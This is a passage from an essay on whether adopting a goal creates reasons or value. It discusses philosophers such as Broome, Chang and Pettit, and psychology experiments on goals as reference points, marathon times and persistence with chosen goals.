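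Defenders of the objection can reply that they chose defective intentions deliberately, because when an intention is sound, there are already good reasons for the action, and it is hard to tell whether the intention adds anything. Ties are the exception, but Bratman can explain the intuition that Ana should carry on with the marathon by saying that she has no cause to reopen the question. The comparison with love is also imperfect. People can't fall in love by deciding to, but they can form an intention in a second, and this ease is what made bootstrapping look suspicious. Still, Smith argues only for suspending judgement about whether intentions that come from sound deliberation are reasons, and his criticism of the cases is good enough to justify that.

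Piller disputes a different part of the objection, the charge that the reason would come from nothing. He distinguishes facts about what counts as a reason for what, which nobody creates, from the things that count as reasons, which people often create. When you promise to wash a friend's car, you create a promise, and because promises are reasons to do what was promised, you now have a reason to wash it. An intention could give you a reason in the same way.

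Piller then considers whether the idea has absurd results. He agrees with Broome that a mistaken decision to go to Paris gives you no reason to go, but explains this with a principle that also applies to beliefs. He imagines a philosopher with a pile of rejection letters who believes he is better than average and infers that his luck will change. The inference is fine, but the conclusion is as unreasonable as the belief it rests on. Beliefs can still support other beliefs, but an irrational belief doesn't make the conclusions drawn from it rational. Piller thinks Broome's case shows the same about intentions.

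Broome has another case that is closer to Ana's. You have no reason for or against some act, and you happen to decide to do it. If intentions were reasons, you would now be obliged to do it, which Broome finds implausible. Piller replies with a lottery. You can benefit only one of two equally deserving people, so you decide to toss a coin and give the benefit to one of them if it lands heads. You could just as well have assigned heads to the other. But once the coin lands heads, you have a strong reason to keep to the assignment, and your decision created that reason.

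The lottery does show that a decision can create a reason, but fairness to the two people explains why, and Ana has no obvious counterpart to fairness on her first evening. Intentions also differ from promises. In a passage Piller quotes, Broome explains that you are required to keep a promise, and not merely to avoid promising and then failing to perform, because the promise is in the past and you can't undo it. You can drop an intention at any time, so the same explanation doesn't apply. Piller shows that reasons from intentions would not be magical, but he still needs a principle, comparable to the one about promises, that explains why Ana's intention should give her a reason.

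### Chang on commitment

Ruth Chang, whose view of love illustrated the constitutive reading, agrees that intentions do not create reasons but thinks that commitments can. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013), she intends her account to cover personal projects too, such as writing a book or learning the piano, so it should apply to running a marathon.

Her account depends on the claim that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang calls such options "on a par", and adds parity to the three relations usually assumed to be the only ones, which are better, worse and equal. A small bonus can help to distinguish parity from equality. Suppose someone offers Ana ten pounds to choose the cello over the marathon. If the two were exactly equal, the ten pounds should decide it. If she is still just as torn, and for good reason, they were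 not equal. She might still judge them broadly similar in overall value, unlike a marathon and a game of noughts and crosses.

When options are on a par, the reasons a person already has don't settle what she should do. Chang calls these given reasons, because they come from the world (including the person's desires) and not from an act of will. Chang thinks people can then create further reasons by committing themselves.

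Suppose you are dating Harry, who is in hospital with a full bedpan and no nurse in sight. Before you commit to him, emptying the bedpan is the nurses' job. Afterwards, you may see the full bedpan as a reason to empty it yourself. Chang's explanation is that committing to Harry consists in willing his interests to be reasons for you. She compares this to stipulating what a word means. If you decide that "glig" will mean clearly written, interesting and insightful, it has that meaning for you because you gave it that meaning.

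Chang thinks a dilemma arises if the commitment is simply an intention to treat Harry's interests as reasons, which is roughly the kind of policy Bratman has described. If Harry's interests are not already reasons for you, a clear-headed person who treats them as reasons is pretending. If they already are, the policy does not explain why.

Chang (2020), in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, also contrasts commitments with ordinary ways of acquiring reasons. If a boulder falls in your path, you have a reason to swerve, and if you punch someone on the nose, you have a reason to make amends. In both cases, as with a promise on the usual view, an event makes an existing principle apply. But when you make a commitment, your willing itself makes a consideration a reason.

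This power has limits. Suppose that Harry needs a kidney and your given reasons for and against donating one are on a par. By committing to him, you can make donating what you have most reason to do. But if you are a cancer researcher close to developing a vaccine, and the operation would set back your work, your given reasons favour keeping the kidney, though not by any precise amount. You can still create a reason to donate, which will narrow the gap, but you will still have most reason to keep the kidney. A Mafioso also can't make it right to shoot a rival in the kneecaps by willing it. In the 2020 paper, Chang states the condition for creating reasons more broadly, as the absence of any scale with units that can measure the reasons at stake, as when it makes no sense to say that one option has 3.21 times as much in its favour as another.

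These limits let Chang avoid the two cases that made the bootstrapping objection famous. If your given reasons are against going to Paris, or against racing on a sore tendon, no commitment can make it true that you ought to go or race. She does accept the result that Broome found implausible in the case where reasons don't favour either option. She sees nothing wrong with a person making it true that she ought to do something, as long as her given reasons don't settle what she ought to do.

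Whether Ana's will can give her new reasons depends on whether the marathon and the cello were on a par or exactly equal. If they were on a par, she could commit to the marathon and thereby have most reason to train for it. If they were exactly equal, as two identical tins of soup are, her given reasons would be fully determinate and her will could not create new ones. Long projects that differ in many ways are much more likely to be on a par than exactly equal, so Chang's account probably applies to her.

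A commitment lasts only as long as the willing does, so if Ana stops willing the marathon to be a source of reasons, the reasons she created disappear. Chang answers the worry that this makes commitments too easy to leave by pointing to their effects. Harry will have come to rely on you, and his reliance gives you reasons that remain after you withdraw. Ana's brother relies on her in a similar way. But on the first evening nobody relies on Ana, so the account allows her to commit to the marathon on Monday and the cello on Tuesday. Chang needs something like Bratman's point about the drawbacks of repeated switching to explain what would be wrong with that.

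The account also relies heavily on willing, which Chang deliberately leaves undefined, saying only that it involves putting one's agency behind something. A sceptic may suspect that willing is just a form of intention. Chang can reply that, unlike an intention, it need not lead to any plan or action. She describes an unhappy wife who despises her husband and has no desire to help him, but is still committed to him. The example helps distinguish commitment from intention, but it also limits how far the account can support the constitutive reading, because Ana could have a reason to attend to her split times, and recognise it as a reason, without feeling any of the concern that spoils her mornings.

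### Pettit's criticism and the idea of accountability

In *On Three Dogmas of Normativity*, Pettit (2023) accepts that options can be on a par but doubts that the will can create reasons. He starts from a story about how creatures like us might have come to think in terms of values. They need to rely on one another, so each tries to convince the others that she is reliable. If she reports her desires as an observer would and then fails to act on them, she can say that she misread her own mind. She gives up that excuse if she instead declares, as someone who has made up her mind, that something is worth doing. Such declarations are safe only if they rest on features that she will still find attractive when her mood changes, and those features are her values.

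As these commitments accumulate, a person builds up a self that she and others rely on. This resembles Chang's idea of putting oneself behind a consideration, but Pettit denies that this investment in a self plays the same role as values in determining what a person should do. He also denies that it is under her control, because she would have to be able to withdraw it when she wished, and people can't dismantle who they are at will.

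Pettit's point about control is persuasive for commitments that have shaped someone's life, such as being a parent or a doctor, but weaker for a marathon. In her first week Ana could drop the marathon without becoming a different person, though she might find it harder to stop being someone who finishes what she starts. It may therefore be best to treat the marathon and finishing what she starts as two attachments, and to apply Chang's account only to the marathon, which she can give up.

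In Pettit's story, people commit themselves by addressing others, which suggests another way to understand Ana's commitment. The philosopher Stephen Darwall calls reasons "second-personal" when they depend on someone's standing to make demands of a person and hold her to account. On a second-personal account of commitment, Ana commits to the marathon by holding herself accountable for running it, which is something like making a promise to herself.

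The traditional objection is that a promise to oneself can't bind, because the person who receives a promise can always release the one who made it. Connie Rosati, whom Chang cites in her 2013 paper, answers that breaking a promise to yourself differs from changing your mind about whether to hold yourself to it. Ana lets herself down if she stays in bed on a wet Tuesday while still holding herself to her training, but not if she thinks it over and releases herself.

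The second-personal account captures something that Broome's requirement misses. Broome's requirement lets a person restore coherence by dropping her goal as soon as it becomes inconvenient, whereas the second-personal account requires a genuine release. But Ana also judges whether her own release was genuine. The account explains why she would feel guilty about a missed run better than it explains why running matters, because she could hold herself just as strictly to a pointless goal. Chang treats promises, including promises to oneself, as a separate matter. A promise needs someone to receive it, but a person can commit to a project without anyone taking note.

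### Bratman's appeal to self-governance

Bratman's position has changed more than once. According to Piller, Bratman argued in 1981 that an irrational intention could make it rational to do what one intends, before his 1987 book gave the bootstrapping objection its standard form. Smith summarises a more recent argument, from a 2009 article, in which Bratman claims that keeping means and ends coherent is part of governing one's own life. If people have a reason to govern their own lives, they therefore have a reason to be coherent, whether or not coherence is useful on a given occasion. An existing intention can then sometimes give people a reason to take the means to what they intend.

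This would give Ana, once she has decided, a new reason to send in her entry form, but it would not make running itself any more worthwhile. The argument also seems to avoid the weak-willed case, because someone who acts against her own settled judgement is hardly governing herself. Evil plans are harder for the argument to handle. Iago, the villain of *Othello*, pursues his aims with great coherence, and Smith notes that Bratman ends his article worrying that Iago's intentions may give him a reason to act wrongly. Broome would also object that Ana could satisfy a reason to be coherent by giving up the marathon, so something more is needed to turn it into a reason to enter.

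### Is achieving a goal good for the person who has it?

The claim that a decision gives Ana a reason to act is separate from the claim that achieving one's goals is part of well-being, meaning how well a person's life goes for her. Suppose Ana finishes the marathon in October alongside a man who entered on a whim the night before. They are equally healthy and equally pleased at the finish, but only Ana has achieved something she had aimed at for nine months. If this makes her life go better in one respect, finishing has a worth for her that it would not have had without the goal.

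That is very close to an adopted value on the constitutive reading. It is also compatible with the bootstrapping objection, because a philosopher can deny that intending to run is a reason to run and still hold that success would benefit Ana because the marathon is her goal. Her reason to train would then come from the benefit. Raz himself held a similar view in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), arguing that a person's well-being depends largely on success in worthwhile goals and relationships that she has made her own. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon likewise included success in one's rational aims among the things that make a life go well.

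The main objection concerns worthless goals. If Ana had set out to count the blades of grass in her local park and reached an accurate total in October, it is hard to believe that this would have made her life better. Raz and Scanlon can agree, because they require the goal to be worthwhile or the aim to be rational. But a critic may then ask whether adopting the goal adds anything, or whether the benefit comes entirely from the value of running a marathon. They can answer that both are necessary, because the man who entered on a whim did the same valuable thing and Ana still got something from it that he did not.

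By contrast, Simon Keller argues in *Welfare and the Achievement of Goals* (2004) that achieving a goal benefits a person in one respect even if the goal is crazy, immoral or self-destructive. This is less strange than it sounds, because the benefit may be small and the harm from the goal enormous. If two people waste a summer counting grass, and one finishes while the other loses count in August, many would say that the one who finished did slightly better. Others would say that she only avoided a disappointment, and that if neither cared about the result afterwards, neither did better. The example doesn't settle whether achieving such a goal is a benefit, but the view restricted to worthwhile goals has the advantage of not needing to settle it.

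Even the restricted view gives Ana no reason to prefer the marathon to the cello before she chooses, since success in either would benefit her. It also doesn't clearly give her a reason to persist. If she wholeheartedly took up the cello in March, playing it well would become the success that mattered, though she would have less time to achieve it. Scanlon adds that people rarely pursue their goals to improve their own well-being. Ana trains because she wants to run a marathon, and any benefit to her well-being is a by-product.

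The table applies each view to Ana on the evening she decides, assuming that she thought sensibly and that nobody yet relies on her.

| View | Does she have a new reason? | How strong is it? | Does it survive a change of mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broome, and Bratman in 1987 | No, but her plans must fit together | Not applicable | Not applicable; giving up the goal also restores coherence |
| Raz on reasons | Yes, reasons conditional on the goal now apply, because the marathon is worthwhile | It depends on the act and its place in the goal | No |
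| Smith | Undecided | If it exists, perhaps enough to break a tie | No |
| Piller | Possibly, since her intention is not irrational | Left open | No, if the intention was the reason |
| Chang | Yes, if she commits and the options were on a par | Enough to settle the choice, never enough to overturn given reasons | No |
| Pettit | No, the will does not create reasons | Not applicable | Not applicable, but she cannot shed the self she has built at will |
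| Second-personal account | Yes, a reason to keep faith with herself | Comparable to a promise to herself | Only until she genuinely releases herself |
| Bratman in 2009 | Yes, a reason to take the means | One consideration among others | No |
| Raz and Scanlon on well-being | Yes, success would now benefit her, because the goal is worthwhile | It depends on how much the goal matters in her life | No, if she gives up the goal wholeheartedly |
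| Keller on well-being | Yes, and she would have one even if the goal were worthless | Possibly slight, and open to being outweighed | No, if she no longer has the goal |

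## How a goal changes the worth of outcomes

Ana's decision may have changed how much particular results matter to her, apart from any reasons it gave her. In January she would have been proud to finish the marathon at all. By March she has set a target of four hours, and the thought of finishing in 4:10 annoys her. Psychologists study such changes by giving people goals, or asking about goals they already have, and then measuring what they do and how they feel.

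Much of the early research was about performance. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who developed goal-setting theory, found that people achieve more with a specific, difficult goal than when told to do their best. In 1975 Latham and a colleague studied drivers of logging trucks, who had been loading their trucks to about 60 per cent of the legal weight limit. Once the drivers had a goal of 94 per cent, their loads rose to around 90 per cent without extra pay. According to the theory, goals have this effect only when people are committed to them, are able to reach them and get feedback on their progress.

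The drivers may have learned how much wood the company wanted without coming to value full trucks. But Locke and Latham also claim that adopting a goal creates discontent with the present state, because a goal is a standard for judging results as well as something to aim at. People with harder goals tend to be less satisfied with the same performance, and on this theory their dissatisfaction is partly why they try harder.

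### The goal as a reference point

Chip Heath, Richard Larrick and George Wu made this idea more precise in *Goals as Reference Points* (1999). They drew on prospect theory, in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. The reference point is often what a person already has, but Heath, Larrick and Wu argued that it can also be a goal.

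Jason Collins, in *Reference dependence*, retells one of their examples. Sally and Trish usually do 25 sit-ups each. One day Sally sets a goal of 31 and Trish a goal of 39, and both stop, very tired, after 35. Sally is four ahead of her goal and Trish is four short. If Sally is pleased and Trish is disappointed, only their goals can explain the difference in this story.

Prospect theory describes how gains and losses feel with a value function, which has two notable properties. One is loss aversion, meaning that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. The other is diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each further step away from the reference point matters less. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated the function from choices between gambles as

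v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses

where x is the distance from the reference point. If we borrow these figures for running, missing the target by one minute costs Ana 2.25 units, while beating it by a minute brings her 1. If she is already half an hour over, one more minute costs her only about 1.3.

Diminishing sensitivity implies that people will work harder as they get close to a goal. Au and Feldman repeated the 1999 studies in 2024 and found strong support for this prediction. They also found that people with closer subgoals were more likely to achieve the overall goal. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Goals as Reference Points*, lists their replication as successful.

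Neither property captures the satisfaction of having done what one set out to do. We can represent it by adding a jump in value at the goal. Suppose that before Ana set a target, each minute she cut from her time was worth 1 unit to her. Suppose also that with a target of four hours, each minute is worth 2 units while she is still short of it and 1 unit once she has beaten it, and that reaching it adds 5 units. These numbers are invented and leave out diminishing sensitivity.

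| Finishing time | Worth without a target | Worth with a four-hour target | Gain over a time one minute slower, with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:02 | −2 | −4 | 2 |
| 4:01 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| 4:00 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| 3:59 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 3:58 | 2 | 7 | 1 |

The minute between 4:01 and 4:00 is worth 7 units, 2 for the minute itself and 5 for reaching the target. It used to be worth 1, so the other 6 look like an adopted value. The next minute is still worth 1.

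Ana ranks the finishing times in the same order with or without the target, since she always prefers a faster one. The target changes how much she will give up to save a minute. Suppose that with ten kilometres to go, each minute she saves adds 3 units of discomfort. Without a target, she would not speed up. With the target, if she is on course for 4:04, saving four minutes raises the worth of her time from −8 to 5. That gain of 13 exceeds the 12 units of added discomfort, so she speeds up. If she is on course for 4:06, she would gain 17 but add 18 units of discomfort, so she gives up on the target. In a race full of runners like her, many would finish at four hours or just under, and few would finish just over.

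The size of the penalty for falling short probably depends on the goal. In experiments reported by Mellers and colleagues (2021), people showed loss aversion when the reference point was a good outcome, but when it was a bad one, doing better pleased them more than doing worse hurt. *Reference point theory* (Mellers and Yin, 2023) lists the reference points as expected exam grades of B or D, exercise goals of 7 or 27 sit-ups, and headphone prices of 120 or 310 dollars. If Ana regards four hours as a rather poor time she has settled for, the 2 and the 1 in her value function might swap.

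Goals also affect one another. *Multiple Goals as Reference Points* describes four studies of people with one academic goal and one fitness goal. People showed loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity for each goal separately, but succeeding at one and failing at the other felt worse than the sum of the two feelings. So if Ana reached her race target in the week she failed an exam, we could not work out how she felt by adding 5 units for the race to a negative number for the exam.

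### Marathon runners and their targets

Readers of the sit-up stories had to imagine how somebody would feel. In *Goals as Reference Points in Marathon Running* (2018), Alex Markle, George Wu and colleagues studied real races instead. They asked 1,801 runners with a stated target time how satisfied they expected to be with various results, and how satisfied they were with the time they ran. Satisfaction depended on the time relative to the target, with a jump at the target itself. Runners' earlier times acted as a second reference point, so a runner who missed her target could still take comfort in beating her previous time. Ana has never run a marathon, so her target is her only reference point.

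*A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023), a review of research on goals, cites this dependence on targets as evidence that goals help determine which outcomes people find rewarding. But the runners chose their own targets. Someone who has dreamed for years of breaking four hours is likely to make that her target, and she would have been miserable at 4:01 whether or not she had written it down. On the revealing reading, the runners were like her, and their targets only show what they already cared about. Runners also tend to pick targets close to the times their training has led them to expect, so some of the disappointment at 4:01 may be surprise at running slower than expected.

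There is also a problem with asking people how they feel, because the question may change how they value outcomes. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* discusses an experiment in which Hayes and Wedell interrupted a learning task to have some participants rate their feelings about the options and others rate the amount of reward they expected. The participants who rated amounts were later less influenced by the context in which they had met each option. A satisfaction survey may therefore lead people to give more weight to comparisons with a target.

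Finishing times avoid this problem because nobody has to describe a feeling. Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2014), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, collected 9,524,071 marathon times, and the version published in 2017 has 9,789,093. They found far more runners than expected finishing just under round numbers such as four hours, as in the imaginary race full of Anas. The bunching came partly from how runners planned their races and partly from how they adjusted their effort near the finish line. Qualifying times for the Boston Marathon, pacesetters and running alongside others could not account for the pattern. A simple model based on prospect theory reproduced its general shape, using earlier laboratory estimates of loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity.

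These data are good evidence that some minutes are worth much more to runners than others. The runners are unlikely to have had a prior attachment to 240 minutes as such, since four hours is a round number only because of how we divide up the day. But the finishing times don't include the runners' goals. A runner with no target might sprint for 3:59 because her colleagues will ask on Monday whether she broke four hours. That minute would then matter to her because of a shared convention, even though she hadn't adopted a goal.

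### Experiments that give people a goal

Researchers can separate the effect of a goal from the reasons for choosing it by deciding at random who gets one. Norbury, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Different components of cognitive-behavioral therapy affect specific cognitive mechanisms*, did this with an online game. At each river in the game, players chose between two routes. One offered more coins but required more effort, in the form of rapid clicking for up to ten seconds. The researchers set the required effort as a percentage of each player's fastest clicking in practice and converted the coins into real money at the end.

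Everyone played the game twice. Between games, half the players read about the importance of setting achievable goals. Before each block of trials in the second game, these players chose how many coins to aim for, and they could watch their progress towards that number. The other half read about types of computer game and rated how much they liked them.

The researchers modelled the worth of a route as

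V = r × reward − e × effort

where r is how much a player cares about coins and e is how much effort puts her off. Suppose that r is 1, and that a player must choose between three coins for 30 per cent effort and five coins for 80 per cent. If e is 4, both routes are worth 1.8 and she is equally likely to take either. If e falls to 3, the harder route is ahead by half a unit and she takes it about 62 per cent of the time.

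Setting a goal lowered e by an estimated 0.31 in the first sample of 100 people and 0.37 in a second sample of 102. In a further experiment with 197 people, goal setting lowered e by 0.69 compared with an exercise in reinterpreting unpleasant events, which suggests that not just any therapeutic exercise has this effect. The weight on coins changed less, with a small increase in the second sample only. But in the first two samples, players with goals reported more pleasure in winning coins, a greater sense of achievement and less boredom. We would conclude from their choices that effort put them off less, but from their ratings that the coins had become more valuable to them.

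Players were randomly assigned to set goals, so differences in what they cared about beforehand are not a plausible explanation. This is the best evidence in this section that setting goals can change how people trade one thing against another. But the players with goals also read advice and saw a display of their progress, so it is less clear which part of the procedure was responsible. Norbury and colleagues acknowledge that some players may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. The model also has no term for the goal, so if players were simply drawn to whichever route brought them closer to their number, part of that pull would appear in the model's estimates as a lower dislike of effort, even if that dislike had not changed.

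The players in that game chose their own numbers, as Ana chose four hours. The press release *Understanding consumer behavior* (2010) describes experiments in which Ying Zhang and colleagues tested whether it matters who does the choosing. In one, people who had picked their own essay topic put in more effort as they went on, while people with an assigned topic put in less. In another, half the participants chose between campaigns for forest conservation and energy saving, and the rest were randomly assigned one. The researchers also varied how much work supporting the campaign took. Among people who had chosen, those who did more work said afterwards that they cared more about the issue, while among people with an assigned campaign, those who did more work said they cared less.

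Zhang and colleagues suggest that people treat their own effort as a sign of how much they care. When people work hard for a cause they picked, they infer that it must be important to them, but when somebody imposed the cause, hard work feels like a loss of freedom. People may like something more just because they chose it, but that would not explain why the amount of work mattered.

This explanation resembles the revealing reading, because people think they are finding out what they already valued. But here the researchers had determined how much work the campaign took, so the work was poor evidence of what people had cared about before. If the explanation is right, people misread their effort and came to care more as a result, or at least to say they did. Ana could do the same. After three months of early mornings, she may conclude that running has always meant a great deal to her, and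 believing this may help make it matter that much from then on. If her doctor had ordered her to train, the same mornings might have put her off running.

### Meaningless pictures as rewards

Samuel McDougle, Gaia Molinaro, Anne Collins and their colleagues ran a series of experiments using abstract computer-generated patterns called fractals, which, unlike forests and coins, had almost no worth to people beforehand. For *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals* (2020), McDougle, Ballard and colleagues told people which fractal was their goal and then used it as feedback for their choices. People learned from fractals they had seen only once. Brain scans showed reward-like signals in circuits that use dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward. The published version, *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent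 Outcomes*, adds that prefrontal areas involved in deliberate control may help to shape these signals.

Molinaro and Collins, in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, compared fractals labelled as goals with ordinary points. Participants repeatedly saw six images and had to learn by trial and error which of three keys went with each, so guessing would have been right 33 per cent of the time. In some blocks, a correct answer earned the message "+1". In others, it produced a fractal that the instructions had labelled as the goal, and a wrong answer produced a different fractal. When the two fractals changed on every trial, 90 participants answered correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for points. When the same two fractals were used throughout, another 93 participants answered correctly 76 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for points.

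The participants in the second group also rated how much they liked the two fractals, on a scale from 1 to 5. Before the instructions, their ratings of the two differed by only 0.05. After the task, they rated the goal fractal 0.65 higher than the other. The experimenters chose at random which fractal was the goal, so the participants' previous tastes cannot explain this. The change was small and the object trivial, but the participants started with almost no preference between the fractals, much like Ana with the marathon and the cello.

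The learning results are harder to interpret, because a participant who sees the goal fractal knows that she pressed the right key and can use that information without valuing the fractal, just as Ana can use a split time to check that she is on course. In *When 0 is good*, Pan, Molinaro and Collins asked 90 participants to pursue "+0" and avoid "+1". They answered 77 per cent correctly, compared with 83 per cent when they pursued "+1" as usual. The model that best fitted their answers combined working memory, the short-term store for what one is currently thinking about, with a habit-like process that ignores how good an outcome is. It did better than a model in which people learned gradually from reward. The participants' success therefore does not establish that the goal made zero rewarding, since a person can learn well from goal outcomes without relying on the kind of reward learning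 that would show she valued them.

The brain signals somewhat strengthen the case for a change in value, but they are also ambiguous. Pan and colleagues cite work by Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav, who found that the brain's "value network" responds strongly to outcomes that match a person's goal even when they conflict with what she finds rewarding. The signals may therefore reflect success at the goal rather than the outcome's worth. The liking ratings avoid this ambiguity, because participants can recognise the correct answer without liking the picture that indicates it.

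The timing of these effects is relevant to the choice between the causal and constitutive readings. People could use a fractal as a goal immediately after a single instruction, as we would expect on the constitutive reading if using it this way counts as valuing it. Their liking for it grew during the task, which looks more like a causal effect. Both may have occurred, with the goal giving the fractal a role at once and experience gradually making it attractive.

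Molinaro and Collins (2026), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, propose that people at first hold the goal in working memory and compare each outcome with it, which leaves less capacity for learning. If the goals stay consistent, they suggest, people find a simple rule for recognising success and store it in long-term memory, after which it takes little effort to apply. In one experiment, 54 participants learned less well as the number of goal pictures in a block rose from one to four. In another, 51 participants learned better when one feature, such as colour, distinguished all the goal pictures than when they had to consider colour, shape and filling together.

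Ana's split times fit this proposal. A four-hour marathon requires an average of about 5 minutes 41 seconds per kilometre, so she can reduce a complicated ambition to one number on her watch. Molinaro and Collins connect such rules with what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, in which people gradually come to pursue a simple measure at the expense of the richer values it stood for. Ana took up running partly for her health, but chasing her target pace could lead her to run on a sore tendon.

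### When the goal is over

If Ana's target affects what she values only while she has it, a fast kilometre should go back to its old worth when she gives up the marathon. If training has caused a new value, she might still care about running one. A good test would assign goals at random, release people from them, and measure what they value some weeks later. Norbury and colleagues ran each experiment in a single session and measured choices while players were still pursuing their targets, so their results don't show whether the change outlasts the goal.

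The liking ratings for the fractals come closer. Participants gave the last ones after the learning task, when they had nothing left to gain from the goal fractal, and they still preferred it, though this was within the same session. In another of their 2026 experiments, Molinaro and Collins varied whether a picture kept its label as goal or non-goal from trial to trial, and people learned less well when the labels changed. People may still have placed some value on a picture after it stopped being the goal, or they may just have had trouble remembering which label was current.

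Even a lasting preference might not depend on having adopted the goal. *On the origin of the reward function* describes how people come to value neutral things for their own sake after repeatedly encountering them alongside something they already find rewarding, or watching someone else do so. The goal fractal always appeared with a correct answer, and people generally like being right. Ana's friend, who comes to every session but has no target of her own, could develop a lasting fondness for fast kilometres through the same process. To show that adopting the goal makes the difference, an experiment would have to give both women the same experiences but only one of them a goal.

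The marathon surveys suggest another way a target could have lasting effects. Since runners judge a new race partly by their earlier times, Ana's October time will probably become a standard for her next marathon. If the four-hour target makes her run faster than she otherwise would, it will raise that standard, even if she never thinks about the target again.

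## Why people keep a goal when a better option appears

If Ana sticks with the marathon in February despite a better offer to take up the cello, she may have come to value the marathon more, or she may not have reconsidered her choice. Psychologists have tried to distinguish between such explanations by letting people choose one of two equally good options and then improving the other.

### Two restaurants and a drift

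Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, had 50 students steer a hungry figure across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two restaurants in as few steps as possible. Both restaurants were the same distance away, between 8 and 12 steps. The students knew that each step had a 10 per cent chance of a drift pushing the figure off course. The instructions did not mention choosing a restaurant or sticking to it.

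In the tenth and final round, the researchers controlled the drift. After a student took her first step towards one restaurant and away from the other, they moved the figure one square in the opposite direction. If she had been eight steps from each restaurant, she was now nine steps from the one she had headed for and seven from the other. Of the 50 students, 35 went to the farther restaurant anyway. The researchers also ran 50 simulated players that maximised expected reward with some random error, and none of them went to the farther restaurant.

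Some students may not have cared about a difference as small as two extra steps, but that would not explain the 70 per cent figure, because students with no reason to prefer either restaurant should have split about evenly. In earlier rounds, random drift sometimes left the two restaurants equally far away, and students continued to their original choice in 30 of those 41 cases.

A second experiment tested whether people give up options on purpose. Twenty students came to crossroads where one path led to only one of two restaurants and the other kept both within reach. Neither path was longer, so a reward maximiser would have been indifferent. Students took the path to a single restaurant 86 per cent of the time when the crossroads came four steps into the journey, but had no reliable preference when it came at the start.

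An online replication found a sharper contrast, with 64 per cent taking the single-restaurant path after four steps, compared with 34 per cent at the start. The preference disappeared in another group, who saw the same walls but with the restaurants moved slightly so that both paths kept both options open. People seem to keep their options open until they have made up their minds, and then close them. Bratman had expected people to bind themselves like this only in special cases.

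In a third experiment, 20 students moved a figure on a screen to eat dots. Two dots were visible at a time, and whenever the figure ate one, a new one appeared. When the new dot and the old dot were equally far away, students chose the old one about 57 per cent of the time. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the students had already planned their next move while they were finishing the current one.

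We can use their results to estimate how much such a plan was worth. Across all distances, the rule that best fitted the choices was

log-odds of choosing the leftover dot = 0.47 + 0.56d

where d is the number of steps by which the leftover dot is closer, and log-odds of zero mean an even chance. The log-odds reach zero when d is about −0.84, so students would travel almost one step farther for the dot they already had in mind. Some of this advantage may have come from familiarity, since they had had longer to see where the leftover dot was.

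### Choosing before seeing the cost

The students in these games had already taken a few steps towards their goal. Chu and Schulz (2022), in *Because I want to*, tested people who had not yet started. Fifty-six adults read four short stories online, each with a choice of whom to help, such as hungry kittens or lost ones. One option always took more work, for example 20 mouse clicks instead of 5.

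Of these adults, 29 saw how much work each kind of help would take before they chose, and they picked the harder task in an average of 1.14 stories out of 4. The other 27 chose first and then learned that their choice was the harder one. When the researchers asked whether they wanted to continue or switch, they kept the harder task in an average of 2.89 stories out of 4.

People may keep to a goal because being asked whether they want to switch can sound like a challenge to stand by their word. A second experiment tested this by asking 41 adults the same question in every story, but in half the stories they first learned that the kittens they had chosen had already received help. On average, they kept to the harder task in 1.41 of the 2 ordinary stories, but in only 0.85 of the 2 (about 42 per cent) where the problem was already solved, so the question alone does not explain their persistence.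 Still, 42 per cent is higher than the 29 per cent for people in the first experiment who knew the costs from the start. The comparison is rough because the experiments were separate, but it suggests that a few people kept to a goal that no longer had much point.

Children aged four to six did much the same when the task was to copy simple or complicated drawings. In a group of 42, those who chose first took the harder drawing in 2.81 of 4 stories, compared with 1.14 for those who saw the drawings first. Another 21 children kept to the harder drawing in 1.5 of 2 ordinary stories and in 1 of 2 where the problem had gone away. Chu and Schulz were still collecting the children's data when they reported these results. They tested young children partly because a comparison that a five-year-old can make should take an adult almost no effort.

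According to the paper, people may have felt loyal to the particular kittens they had chosen, because the stories involved helping somebody. But students also kept to the restaurants they had chosen, and loyalty is less likely to explain that because people don't owe a restaurant anything.

### Goals that take time

Most real goals take longer than this, and progress towards a goal gives people an ordinary reason to continue. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) used a fishing game to separate this reason from mere persistence. (Eleanor Holton is a neuroscientist, not the philosopher Richard Holton.) On each turn, players could add crab, octopus or fish to a net, and the amount of each on offer changed between turns. They earned 25 pence for every full net. A net could hold only one kind of animal, so switching to another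 meant throwing away the catch.

Suppose a player's net holds 40 animals and already contains 20 crabs. If she can add either 5 crabs or 8 octopuses per turn, filling the net with crabs will take four more turns, while throwing the crabs away and switching to octopuses will take five, so she should stay with crabs. If the crab offer falls to 2, staying will take ten turns, so she should switch. This calculation assumes that the offers will not change again. Holton and colleagues compared players with a model that simulated how the offers might change and chose the animal likely to fill the net soonest. The 30 players followed the model fairly closely but were slower to switch, and they became more reluctant as the net filled.

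In a separate session, the three animals flashed on the screen for half a second before each turn, and players clicked where each one had been. Their answers had no effect on the game. They were faster and more accurate for the animal they were collecting, and players with a larger accuracy advantage tended to persist more (a correlation of 0.50). This does not show that attention caused the persistence, because people who are determined to collect an animal may pay more attention to it.

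In brain scans, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), which lies low in the middle of the front of the brain, tracked players' progress even between decisions, and did so more strongly in people who persisted more. To test whether the region contributes to persistence, the researchers recruited 26 people with brain damage and analysed data from 23. The five with damage to the vmPFC persisted less than the other patients and filled each net about 0.8 of a turn sooner on average. Five is a very small sample, but if these patients had been confused or choosing at random, they would probably have done worse than the others.

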